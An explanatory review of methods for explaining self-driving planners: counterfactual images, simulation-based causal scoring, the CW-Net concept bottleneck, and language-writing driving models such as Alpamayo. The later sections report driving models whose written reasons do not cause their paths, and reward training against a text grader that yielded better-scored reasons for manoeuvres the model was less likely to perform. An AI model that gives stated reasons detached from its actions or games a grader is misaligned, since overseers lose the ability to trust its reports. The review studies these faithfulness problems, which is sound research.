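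The obvious way to make such an image, changing the pixels as little as possible until the decision flips, usually fails with a neural network because a pattern too faint to see is often enough to flip it. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples. They are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations, as Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation*, but the change in a counterfactual explanation has to mean something to a person.

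Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, therefore restricted the search to realistic pictures. They used a generator, which is a network that turns a compact code z into a street scene. Let z₀ be the code for the original scene, G the generator, M the model to be explained and y the opposite decision. The method looks for the code z that minimises

L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z, z₀)

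The first term is large while the model still gives its original decision. The second term grows as the new scene departs from the old one, and λ sets its weight. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene fixed and gives each kind of object its own part of the code, so a user can allow changes only to the traffic lights.

Jacob and colleagues applied STEEX to a network that judges from one image whether a car can move forward or should stop. The images it generated flipped the decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Adversarial examples also flip decisions, so the realism of the images is a better measure of the quality of the explanations than this success rate. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower for more realistic ones. STEEX scored 58.8 on driving scenes, against 141.6 for an earlier method. It scored between 10 and 27 on portraits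 of faces, which suggests that street scenes are much harder to generate realistically.

Some of the altered scenes were reassuring because the decision changed when traffic lights changed colour or brake lights went off. Others exposed apparent flaws. Turning a traffic light green was enough to make the network output "move forward" even though a stopped car was blocking the way. Red or green gleams on building fronts could also change the decision.

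STEEX can change a car's appearance but not its position, so it cannot show whether the car's distance affected the decision. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit by generating each scene from up to 40 adjustable blobs. Each blob has a position, size, shape, angle and appearance, and after training it usually corresponds to one object. OCTET can therefore bring the car in front closer or add another car. It also penalises the sum of the changes to each blob, which favours altering only a few objects.

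Zemni and colleagues also tested whether the images help people understand a model. They trained a network to judge whether a car could turn right, with a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left affect its answer. Forty volunteers studied example images with the network's decisions, and half of them also saw a counterfactual image for each example. All forty then predicted the network's decisions on new images. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70 per cent of the time, while the others were right 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. When the researchers asked what the volunteers had learned about the network, 65 per cent of those who had seen counterfactuals mentioned the left side, and none of the others did.

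This test is stronger than asking people whether they like an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights stop making sense when its output is wrong. Such a system would not have helped the volunteers, because the new images came without explanations. But the groups were small, and seven of the 20 people who saw counterfactuals still missed the flaw.

When the method fails, it is typically because the generator cannot draw the relevant scene. If it never learned to draw a child stepping out from behind a parked van, no counterfactual will show one. *SAFE* (2023) also objects that existing methods often alter features the user has selected, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model. The altered scene may then lie well past the point where the decision flips, and so overstate how much had to change. Researchers were still developing counterfactual images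 in 2025, for example in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*.

### Replaying the decision in a simulator

Some lane changes depend on what other drivers are likely to do over the next few seconds, so a single image can't explain them. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CEMA, a method for explaining decisions of this kind. It needs a log of how the vehicles moved and a simulator that can continue the traffic from any moment in many plausible ways.

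Suppose another vehicle cuts in ahead of a self-driving car and slows down, the car changes lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA goes back in the log to a moment before the lane change and simulates the traffic from there 100 times. The other vehicles behave differently from run to run, the car's planner responds, and CEMA records whether the car changes lane. The idea comes from psychological research by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, who propose that people identify causes by imagining how events might have gone and noticing what tends to accompany the outcome.

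A simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, goes like this. In 100 simulations with a slow vehicle ahead, the car changes lane 90 times. In 100 simulations without that vehicle, it changes lane 15 times. The vehicle's score as a cause is the difference between the two rates:

score = 90/100 − 15/100 = 0.75

Now suppose the car was approaching its exit and changed lanes in 85 of the 100 simulations without the slow vehicle. The score would be only 0.05, so "because of the slow vehicle" would be a poor explanation, even though the slow vehicle was there.

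CEMA uses a less direct calculation for other vehicles. It describes each run by yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 was slower than the car. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict from those features whether the car changed lane. CEMA gives the features with the largest weights as the reasons. Because all the vehicles vary at once, some runs may lack both of two causes that would each have been enough alone. This helps when removing one object at a time would fail.

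For the car's own aims, CEMA takes the difference between the average results, such as travel time and collisions, of the runs with the lane change and those without it. If the car needed 20 seconds with the lane change and 26 without it, the reason for changing lanes is that it saves six seconds. A rule-based program then turns the top-ranked items into sentences. In one published example, CEMA's answer was that changing lanes would shorten the time to the goal. Its answer to a follow-up question was that the vehicle ahead would be slower.

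### What the score depends on

The score of 0.75 depends on the simulator as well as the planner. If simulated drivers who slow down tended to speed up again after a second, unlike real drivers, the car would gain less by moving over. It might then do so in only 40 of the 100 runs, which would cut the score to 0.25 even though the real decision had not changed.

Chance is a smaller source of error. With 100 runs on each side, the standard error of the score is

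√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 0.05

so the score would usually fall between about 0.66 and 0.84 if someone repeated the exercise. With only ten runs on each side, it could easily fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA handles both problems well. They repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 simulations. They also blurred the predictions of what other vehicles would do, making the options closer to equally likely. The weights of the main causes hardly changed. But blurring only changes how often each behaviour occurs in the runs, so it doesn't test what happens if the simulated traffic moves unrealistically. The events to be explained also took place in a simulator, where the car had the exact positions of the other vehicles, so these experiments can't show how CEMA would perform with a log from a real road.

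The designers' choices also limit the answers CEMA can give. In these experiments it discarded everything more than five seconds old. Its features described only the movements of vehicles, so it could not have identified a road sign or a pedestrian as a cause.

*Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) uses counterfactual simulation to look for causal links between road users in 3,396 scenes from a real driving dataset. However, finding out which driver influenced another is a different task from explaining a planner's choice.

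### How people rated the simulated reasons

CEMA's reasons agreed with expert explanations of four traffic scenarios, even when the developers added many more vehicles, up to 20 in one scenario. This was not an independent check, because the expert explanations came from the paper that introduced the planner, and Gyevnar and his colleague Stefano Albrecht co-wrote both papers.

The team then showed animated videos of the scenarios to 54 people and asked them to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. In a second survey, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, they saw ten explanations from a pool of five by CEMA and 25 highly rated human ones. The average rating was about 3.3. Human explanations scored 0.16 lower than CEMA's, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who did not know which explanations were CEMA's, the difference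 was 0.22 and statistically significant.

Matching well-written human explanations is a good result for software, but the people who wrote them were guessing from a video, without access to the planner. Their explanations can therefore be used to test whether the software's explanations are plausible, but not whether they are faithful to how the planner made the decision.

Half of the participants in the second survey answered questions about trust before they rated the explanations, and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 higher among those who answered afterwards, from a base of about 1.5. This small rise can't be attributed to CEMA alone, because participants had seen a mixture of its explanations and human ones. Trust remained low overall. Gyevnar and colleagues suspect that people want cars to drive more cautiously, as several participants indicated. In one scenario the car enters a junction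 without stopping to give way. CEMA's explanation, that stopping would have taken longer, may well be the true reason but is unlikely to reassure a passenger.

### Language models that query the simulator

While testing CEMA, the team also asked ChatGPT for explanations and found its answers inconsistent and only sometimes correct. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system that connects a language model to a simulator. The language model receives a description of the scene and the user's question, then sends the simulator commands, for example to remove a vehicle, add one, or make one turn at a given moment. The simulator returns what happened, the language model drafts an explanation, and the cycle repeats for a limited number of rounds. If the language model removes the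 slow vehicle and the car stays in its lane, that single run gives a rough version of the estimate CEMA makes from 100 runs.

The team tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Compared with baselines, it improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 per cent. For four of the five models, it also improved the accuracy of predicting a vehicle's goal by 23 per cent. But another language model judged the explanations and predicted the goals, so the figures do not show whether people would benefit. The language model in AXIS could also introduce errors. It chooses what to simulate, so it could fail to test the vehicle that mattered, and it could write a final explanation that the simulations don't support.

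### Perception or planning?

Heat maps and counterfactual images start from a camera image, so they mostly explain perception. If the network also steers, as Kim and Canny's did, a heat map covers everything from the pixels to the steering angle, but it doesn't separate what the network detected from how it responded. The networks in the STEEX and OCTET experiments judge which actions are possible from one image, without a route or a prediction of how the traffic will move, so they resemble planners only superficially. CEMA and AXIS explain planning and take the results of perception as given.

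In the earlier example, a car brakes because its perception software has classified a litter bin as a child. If CEMA's features included pedestrians, its simulations would show the car driving on when there was no "child", and its explanation would be that the car stopped for a child. That correctly explains the planner's decision. A heat map of the object detector could highlight the bin, and a counterfactual image could show what change in the bin's shape or colour would make the detector classify it correctly. An investigator would therefore need the simulation to identify the object that mattered, and an image method to find out why the software classified it as a child.

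This combination works only if the software keeps a list of detected objects, so that the investigator can delete the "child" from it. For an end-to-end model without such a list, the simulator would have to generate new camera images without the bin, and any flaw in those images could itself change the decision.

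## Can the explanation be part of the planner itself?

CEMA works out why a car acted as it did by rerunning the planner after the event, so its answers depend on a simulator. Engineers can avoid this by designing a planner that must compute its decisions from quantities a person can read. The explanation then consists of numbers that the planner used. Readable cost maps and concept bottlenecks both work this way. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving car company Motional have tested a concept bottleneck, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in a real car. *Nature* published their paper on 2 September 2026.

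### Cost maps

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* describes a network that takes in raw lidar data and a detailed map. It assigns a cost to every position the car could occupy over the period it is planning for. The planner then samples a varied set of trajectories that the car could physically follow and chooses the one with the lowest cost. In its simplest form, the cost of a trajectory τ is the sum of the costs of the positions it passes through:

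C(τ) = Σ_t c(x_t, y_t, t)

Here (x_t, y_t) is the car's position at time t. An engineer can draw these costs on a map of the street, with high costs in red. If the map shows the pedestrian crossing in red two seconds from now but clear after five seconds, the engineer can see why a slower approach scored better than a faster one.

A red patch shows where the car should not be, but not why. The network may have assigned the high cost because of a woman at the kerb, a traffic light or a shadow misclassified as an obstacle. This is less of a problem with the ship's planner that Jose and colleagues describe, because each of its seven costs has a stated purpose. The car's network also outputs the objects it has detected and their predicted movements, so a viewer can see that a red patch coincides with a pedestrian. But unless the network calculates the cost from that detection, something else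 may have caused the red patch.

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed making a network commit to named concepts before it reaches a decision. The first part of the network, g, converts the input x into a score for each concept on a list. The second part, f, calculates the decision y from those scores alone:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

For a car, the list of concepts might include "pedestrian at the crossing" and "red light ahead". To train such a network, people or software must label examples with both the concepts and the right decision.

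Because f takes only the scores as input, an engineer can change one score by hand and run f again. Suppose the car stops with "pedestrian at the crossing" at 0.9, but f switches to driving on when the engineer sets that score to zero. The score was therefore necessary for the stop. This test is harder to run on an ordinary end-to-end model because the engineer would have to generate a realistic street scene without the pedestrian.

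### How CW-Net works

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, describes how the CW-Net team modified a planner that was already trained. The planner receives a description of the scene from the perception software, including the car, other road users, the map and the route. One part of the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories. Another combines each candidate with the scene to produce a list of numbers, z, that people cannot interpret. A final layer, R, converts z into a reward, which is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving. The planner learned these rewards from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's aims from what they do.

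CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones. For candidate i, the change is

original planner: r_i = R(z_i)

CW-Net: c_i = C(z_i), then r′_i = R′(c_i)

C is a classifier that scores concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′ converts those scores into a new reward, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward. A dashboard shows the chosen candidate's concept scores as percentages, next to a map with the detected objects and the planned path.

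The researchers trained only the two new layers and left the rest of the planner unchanged. They trained C on scenes labelled by type, and trained R′ to rank the trajectories that the original planner had chosen above the others. According to MIT News's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data for the concepts consisted of 130 million scenes, each with several labels.

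### Driving performance and concept accuracy

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, using closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's choices affect what happens next. The two differed by less than 1 per cent on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, although it was somewhat weak at starting from a standstill.

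Despite their near-identical averages, the two planners may make different decisions in some scenes. This matters if a company keeps the original planner in control and uses CW-Net only for the display. The concepts shown would then explain the decision of an imitation, and the original planner might have made a different choice or made the same choice on a different basis.

The concepts were much less accurate than the driving results might suggest. On scenes held back from training, the preprint reports an average accuracy of 54 per cent. Average recall, the share of real instances that the classifier found, was 77 per cent. Average precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was only 23 per cent. If these averages applied to cyclists and 100 of 1,000 scenes contained one, CW-Net would detect a cyclist in about 335 scenes, of which about 258 would have none. It would also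 miss the cyclist in 23 of the 100 scenes that did contain one.

Precision depends on the score threshold for a detection, and a driver who sees percentages can ignore the low ones. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results also show classification errors.

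### Three tests in a car

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board. The planner was an early experimental version. Tomov (2026), one of the paper's senior authors, acknowledges in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article on Motional's website, that the planner had "notable gaps".

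In one location the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone and repeated the test. The car stopped in the same place, and the score rose and fell in almost the same way. The team aligned the two runs in time and calculated the distance between their curves, which was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for speed. Unrelated events averaged more than 200.

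This is good evidence that the cone did not make the car stop, but weaker evidence about what did. Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when the "approaching stopped vehicle" score rose above 50 per cent. The design allows that score to influence the choice of trajectory, but other scores could influence it too. A more direct test would be to keep the score low by hand for every candidate trajectory and see whether the planner still stopped the car. The display also doesn't show what raised the score. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner matched the scene to training scenes with that label, but they acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why the planner treated them as similar. Their earlier method, the prototype-wrapper network, compared a situation with specific examples, and they propose combining the two methods.

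The car also stopped repeatedly just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car away from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car set off. Moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, so this test isolated the cause less well than removing the cone did. Kenny and colleagues add that the relationship between the score and the car's speed across all their tests accurately predicted when the car would stop and start here.

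However, this case used a variant of CW-Net that calculated the concept scores in parallel with the decision. The scores did not affect the choice of trajectory, so the design could not guarantee that "close to another vehicle" was the planner's reason. The evidence that it was comes from the correlation and the driver's experiment, and a post-hoc method could have supplied the same kind of evidence.

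In the most important case, the driver had instructions to switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe while approaching a cyclist. The car stopped safely each time, but the "close to cyclist" score stayed below 1 per cent throughout. Anyone who saw only the stops would have concluded that the planner could deal with cyclists. Over time the driver noticed the low score and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

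The team later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the person. A separate rule-based safety system overrode the planner. MIT News describes this system as an emergency braking procedure that took over when the car got too close.

The driver was right to be more cautious, but the low score alone could not have shown how serious the fault was. A classifier with an average recall of 77 per cent can easily miss a cyclist whom the planner avoids for some other reason, perhaps because the cyclist raised the score for "close to another vehicle". The preprint's account of the test attributes the low score to the missing inputs, but its conclusion gives two other possible causes, too few training scenes with cyclists or an ineffective part of the training method. All three faults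 could produce the same low score, but they would need different repairs.

### What "causally faithful" means here

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner bases its final choice solely on the concept scores. A heat map drawn afterwards is not guaranteed to show what caused the choice. Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, it does so because a concept triggered the braking. That claim is too strong, because in the cyclist case the safety system stopped the car while the planner was trying to drive on. CW-Net explains the planner's choice of trajectory, which the car may not follow. A display for drivers would therefore also have to show when another system has overruled the planner.

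If "approaching stopped vehicle" was the planner's real reason for stopping near the cone, the explanation was faithful but described the road wrongly, as with the ship and the false radar echo. An engineer can learn something about the planner from such an explanation, but a passenger who can't see the road clearly may believe a vehicle is there.

The more difficult problem is leakage, in which a concept's score also carries information about something else. Concept scores are graded, so a network can encode other facts that help with the decision in small differences between scores. It might learn to score "close to cyclist" at 0.01 on a straight road and 0.02 before a bend. A driver would read both as "no cyclist", but the final layer could use the difference to slow the car for the bend. The explanation would still be causally faithful in the sense that the score influenced the decision,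 but the concept's name would be misleading.

CW-Net's structure makes leakage a particular concern. The planner chooses among candidate trajectories within a single scene, and R′ can distinguish them only by their concept scores. If "approaching stopped vehicle" described only the scene, every candidate would get the same score for it, and that concept could not help the planner choose.

Suppose the reward is ten times this one score and the other scores have no effect. If braking scores 0.72 and driving on scores 0.70, braking wins by 7.2 to 7.0. The dashboard shows "approaching stopped vehicle: 72%", but the planner chose braking because of the 0.02 difference, and the label doesn't make clear what that difference represents. Sometimes the difference may have a sensible meaning, since a trajectory that passes nearer to a parked car really is closer to another vehicle. In other cases, it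 could reflect almost anything that made the original planner prefer braking.

A driver can't make this comparison because the dashboard shows only the chosen trajectory's scores. It leaves out what Lipton calls the foil, the rejected alternative. If engineers added the scores of a rejected trajectory, such as driving on, the driver would see that the two trajectories scored almost the same.

The performance figures also give some reason to suspect leakage. CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the original planner, even though most of its concept detections were wrong on average. If the scores contained only what their labels describe, such frequent errors should make the driving worse. However, the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to register the damage, and graded scores can be informative even when a yes-or-no cut-off produces many false alarms. Researchers could investigate by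 rounding the scores coarsely before they reach R′ and measuring how much worse the car drives. Some of the loss would come from discarding legitimate information about uncertainty, but a collapse in performance would show that the planner depends on distinctions that the display doesn't explain.

A missing concept can also cause leakage. The designers fix the list of concepts before training. If a tree has fallen across the road and no concept covers it, the planner can brake for it only if the tree changes one of the existing scores. The tree might raise the score for "approaching stopped vehicle", and the car would then stop correctly but display the wrong reason. If no score changed, the planner would treat the blocked road like a clear one. A longer list reduces this problem, but it requires more labelled data and gives the driver more to read.

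### Studies with more people

One safety driver's change of mind is weak evidence about people in general, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 participants. The researchers recreated the main events of the three cases. For each case, they gave an experimental group CW-Net's explanation and a control group a generic one, so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example, that the cone had made the car stop.

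Average agreement was 3.37 in the experimental group and 5.46 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant and large, at about 1.6 standard deviations.

The result shows that people understood the explanations and took them seriously, but not that they would have noticed a false one. Reading that the car had detected a stopped vehicle gave participants an obvious reason to stop blaming the cone, and an equally plausible false explanation might have changed their minds just as much. A third group given deliberately wrong concepts would have tested this. Asking people whether they agree with a belief also measures their mental model less directly than asking them to predict the car's behaviour would.

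Later studies measured how well people could predict the vehicle's behaviour. The Rundown reports an online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a separate study of situation awareness that analysed 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a more demanding comparison than no information. Participants' predictions improved, including in surprising situations. MIT News also reports a significant improvement. Neither account gives the size of the effect, so it is unclear how many mistakes the display would prevent.

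The 99-person study used recordings that Motional made on public roads while a person was driving, so CW-Net's concepts did not cause the car's movements. A label such as "close to cyclist" could still help viewers notice a cyclist and anticipate that the car would slow down. That would improve their situation awareness, but it would not show that they had learned to predict the planner's own errors, as the safety driver began to do in the cyclist tests.

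### From a test track to ordinary driving

The preprint claims to present "the first real-world demonstration" of self-driving cars that give interpretable, causally faithful explanations without losing performance. The accounts from 2026 are more modest. MIT News calls the method new but not the first of its kind, and Tomov writes that most earlier research was confined to simulations. Their wording is easier to defend because the preprint's claim has several conditions, and the pick-up-zone case does not meet the one about causal faithfulness.

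The term "real-world" also needs some qualification, because the evidence of CW-Net controlling a car comes from private sites. Tomov writes that the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. A person drove the car on the public roads.

The Rundown reports that the researchers' project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner. That planner suited the method well because it already generated separate candidates and scored each in a final layer. An end-to-end model that outputs a steering angle directly has no such layer to replace. Engineers could still insert concepts earlier in the network, but they would have to show again that the driving did not get worse.

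According to the project page, drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display in a production car must not distract them. A safety driver deciding whether to take over has to divide their attention between the percentage and the road. In the cyclist tests, the driver learned from the display over repeated approaches and acted differently on later ones. This fits the National Academies committee's view that explanations mainly improve a person's mental model for the next occasion. It also suggests that CW-Net is more immediately useful to test drivers and engineers, who can repeat a manoeuvre and study the scores afterwards, than to a passenger who experiences an unexpected stop once.

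## Does a driving model that describes its reasoning in words say why it acted?

CW-Net can only give reasons from a list that its designers fixed in advance, and a fallen tree isn't on it. The chipmaker NVIDIA and several research groups now build driving models without this limit, which write a sentence or more about the scene and also produce a path. A passenger can read the text easily, but the model may have produced the path for a different reason than the text gives.

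### From written reasons to models that write

Much of the data for this work comes from BDD-X, which Jinkyu Kim and colleagues introduced in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). They hired people online who knew US driving rules, showed them driving videos and asked them to imagine that they were driving instructors. The annotators wrote a description and a justification for each thing the car did. *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reproduces a sample in which the car moves back into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

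The annotators weren't the drivers, so they had no way of knowing whether a driver changed lanes to reach a turning. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) instead uses live commentary from the Sense-Assess-eXplain project, but has only 9.5 hours, compared with more than 77 hours of driving in BDD-X. BDD-X remains a standard benchmark, according to *X-Blocks* (2026).

LINGO-1 (2023), a model from the British self-driving company Wayve, commented on driving and answered questions about it but did not control the car. LINGO-2 (2024) produced both commentary and a path for the car, and Wayve tested it on public roads. Engineers call such systems vision-language-action models.

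### Text after, beside or before the action

How much the text can reveal about the cause of an action depends on the stage at which the model produces the text. Let x be all the model's inputs, such as camera images, the route and the car's recent movement. Let c be the text and a the path.

If the system plans its path from the sensor input and writes the text afterwards, the text is a post-hoc explanation and cannot have caused the path. Kim and colleagues' 2018 system used one network to control the car and another to write explanations. They tied the second network's attention to the first's so that the text would concern the parts of the image the controller gave weight to. Like a heat map, this doesn't establish which features of those parts mattered.

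A model can also produce the text and the path separately from the same internal numbers. OmniDrive, for example, has a planning component that does not take the text as an input. The text and the path will often agree because they share a source, but changing the text would not change the path.

In the arrangement that NVIDIA uses, the text comes first and the path depends on both the text and the scene:

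a ~ p(a | c, x)

The text can now influence the path, but the decoder, the part of the model that produces the path, still receives the images. It could produce the path from the images alone and make no use of the text. CW-Net prevents this because its final layer receives only concept scores. Giving the decoder only sentences would be hard, since "nudge right to clear the truck" leaves out how the road bends. It is more realistic to require that the decision to stop or move right depend on the text, even if the exact curve depends on the images.

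The earlier link, between the scene and the text, also needs checking. A model might write "pedestrian" because someone is usually at that kind of crossing, and then brake because of what it wrote. The text, rather than a pedestrian, would then have caused the braking.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short "chain of causation" linking a driving decision to its causes. In one example, the stated reason for nudging right is to avoid construction barriers. A separate decoder then generates a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. The decoder uses the language model's internal results for the text, the images and the car's recent movement. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same design, so information from the images and movement can reach Alpamayo's decoder without passing through the text.

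The model learned to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. Human labellers watch the two seconds before a decision and mark whatever could have influenced it. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the car's manoeuvre from a fixed list and write a reason using only the factors already marked. This order is meant to stop them from citing events that happened after the decision. Language models such as GPT-5 follow a similar procedure to label data on a larger scale.

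Knowing the outcome can still distort the stated reason. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), people rated reasons that a "teacher" model wrote for training other models. Reasons written when the model was given the driver's actual path scored lower for faithfulness, and contained more serious fabrications, than reasons written without it. NVIDIA's procedure guards against part of this problem, but its labellers still choose among the marked factors after seeing what the car did.

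A more basic difficulty is that the labels explain what a human driver did, and the model learns to write similar sentences about its own paths. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) avoids guessing at a human's reasons by taking both the path and the reason from a rule-based planner, which records the constraints and safety checks it applied. Those reasons are true of the planner, but a network that learns to imitate both outputs could still generate its paths without using its own text.

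NVIDIA has since released larger and further-trained models as part of an open family for companies building robotaxis. According to an NVIDIA post for developers, Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), takes in up to seven camera views, and also labels data and answers questions about the scene. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same basic design as Alpamayo-R1, and NVIDIA promotes it as a way to build interpretability into driving and get beyond "black-box" path planning. Checking that claim requires tests that the usual scores don't include.

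### Scoring the text

For comparing generated reasons with the human ones in BDD-X, *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists BLEU-4, METEOR and CIDEr-D among the standard measures. BLEU-4 counts how many of the generated words, and runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the human sentence. For sentences of equal length, with p₁ to p₄ as the four proportions,

BLEU-4 = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

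Suppose the annotator wrote "because the light ahead is red" and the model writes "because the light ahead is green". Five of the model's six words match, as do four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions, about 0.76 out of 1, even though the model's reason is the opposite of the truth. A correct paraphrase, "As the signal in front shows stop", would score zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the annotator's sentence.

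A grading model can recognise that two differently worded reasons mean the same thing. NVIDIA used one to score Alpamayo-R1's reasons against reference reasons from 0 to 5, and also used the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. In an experiment with a small version of the model, this raised the average score from 3.1 to 4.5. But a separate measure of agreement between text and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the path error rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. The grader checked the text against the image and the reference reason but not against the path, so the model learned to write better reasons for manoeuvres it was less likely to carry out.

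A model can also get high grades for answers that don't depend on the scene. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested models on clean images, degraded images and text alone. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), they found that about 78.6 per cent of the answers in a multiple-choice task about the car's behaviour were "going straight", so a model could do well without any images.

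NVIDIA measures agreement between the text and the path with a program that converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or steering left, and checks whether the text describes the same ones. Each case scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When NVIDIA added this score to the reward, agreement rose to 0.85 and the path error fell to 1.92 metres.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, apply a stricter test to models that write a scene description, a justification and a named manoeuvre. They check five links, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. They use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each link, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link. A model trained only on labelled examples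 passed all five checks in 27.7 per cent of about 20,000 German driving scenes. Further training to reduce path error raised this to 43.4 per cent. Foutter and colleagues note that even a perfect score would not prove that the model used its text to choose the path.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

An invented example shows how a reason can pass all of these tests and still be false. In a recording of human driving, a car approaches a red light at 8 metres per second, and the driver has already begun to brake. The model receives the images and the car's recent movement. It writes "The car slows down because the light ahead is red" and plans a path that stops the car after 16 metres.

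The annotator happened to write the same sentence, so the BLEU score is 1. The grading model gives it 5 out of 5. The car slows down along the path, as the text describes, so the agreement score is also 1.

Now suppose the network has learned to continue whatever the car was doing over the last two seconds. The path stays the same when an engineer changes the text to "The car keeps its speed because the light ahead is green" or turns the light green in the images. But when the engineer replaces the recorded braking with steady driving at 8 metres per second, the path continues for 48 metres over the next six seconds and runs through the red light. The original sentence described the light and the manoeuvre correctly, but the model braked because the car was already braking.

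Experiments suggest that this worry is realistic. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models that received different information. Removing the car's own movement and navigation data greatly lowered planning scores, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. The paper hypothesizes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. However, the models were trained separately, so a model that has the reasoning might still use it.

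### What happens when researchers edit the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this on four finished models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They altered each model's text while keeping the scene the same. Any rewording can slightly change a network's output, so they also measured the effect of paraphrasing each text and subtracted it. The table gives their results for three of the models on 349 real driving events. Each figure is the average distance in metres between the original and altered paths, after that subtraction. The last row shows the effect of blanking out the cameras, for comparison.

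| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert the decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Contradict the decision using a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

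AutoVLA needed some text in the usual place, but the text's meaning had less effect. The fourth model, ORION, gave a similar result on another dataset, where rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the text's meaning much more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. Alpamayo-1.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning and the version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had not, so that training may have strengthened the link between text and path. But deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the path hardly any further than rewording it did. The decoder can apparently produce much the same path from the images alone, so either the text or the images would be enough.

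Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak because even the most effective edit had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since blanking the cameras removes nearly all the car's information about the road. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. A sideways shift of that size is enough to put a car across a lane line.

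A weak response to false text may also be desirable. One edit replaces a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way is clear. A safe model should brake anyway because the cameras still show the pedestrian. But if the decoder can override the text, the text is less reliable as an explanation, because the decoder can act on something the text doesn't mention.

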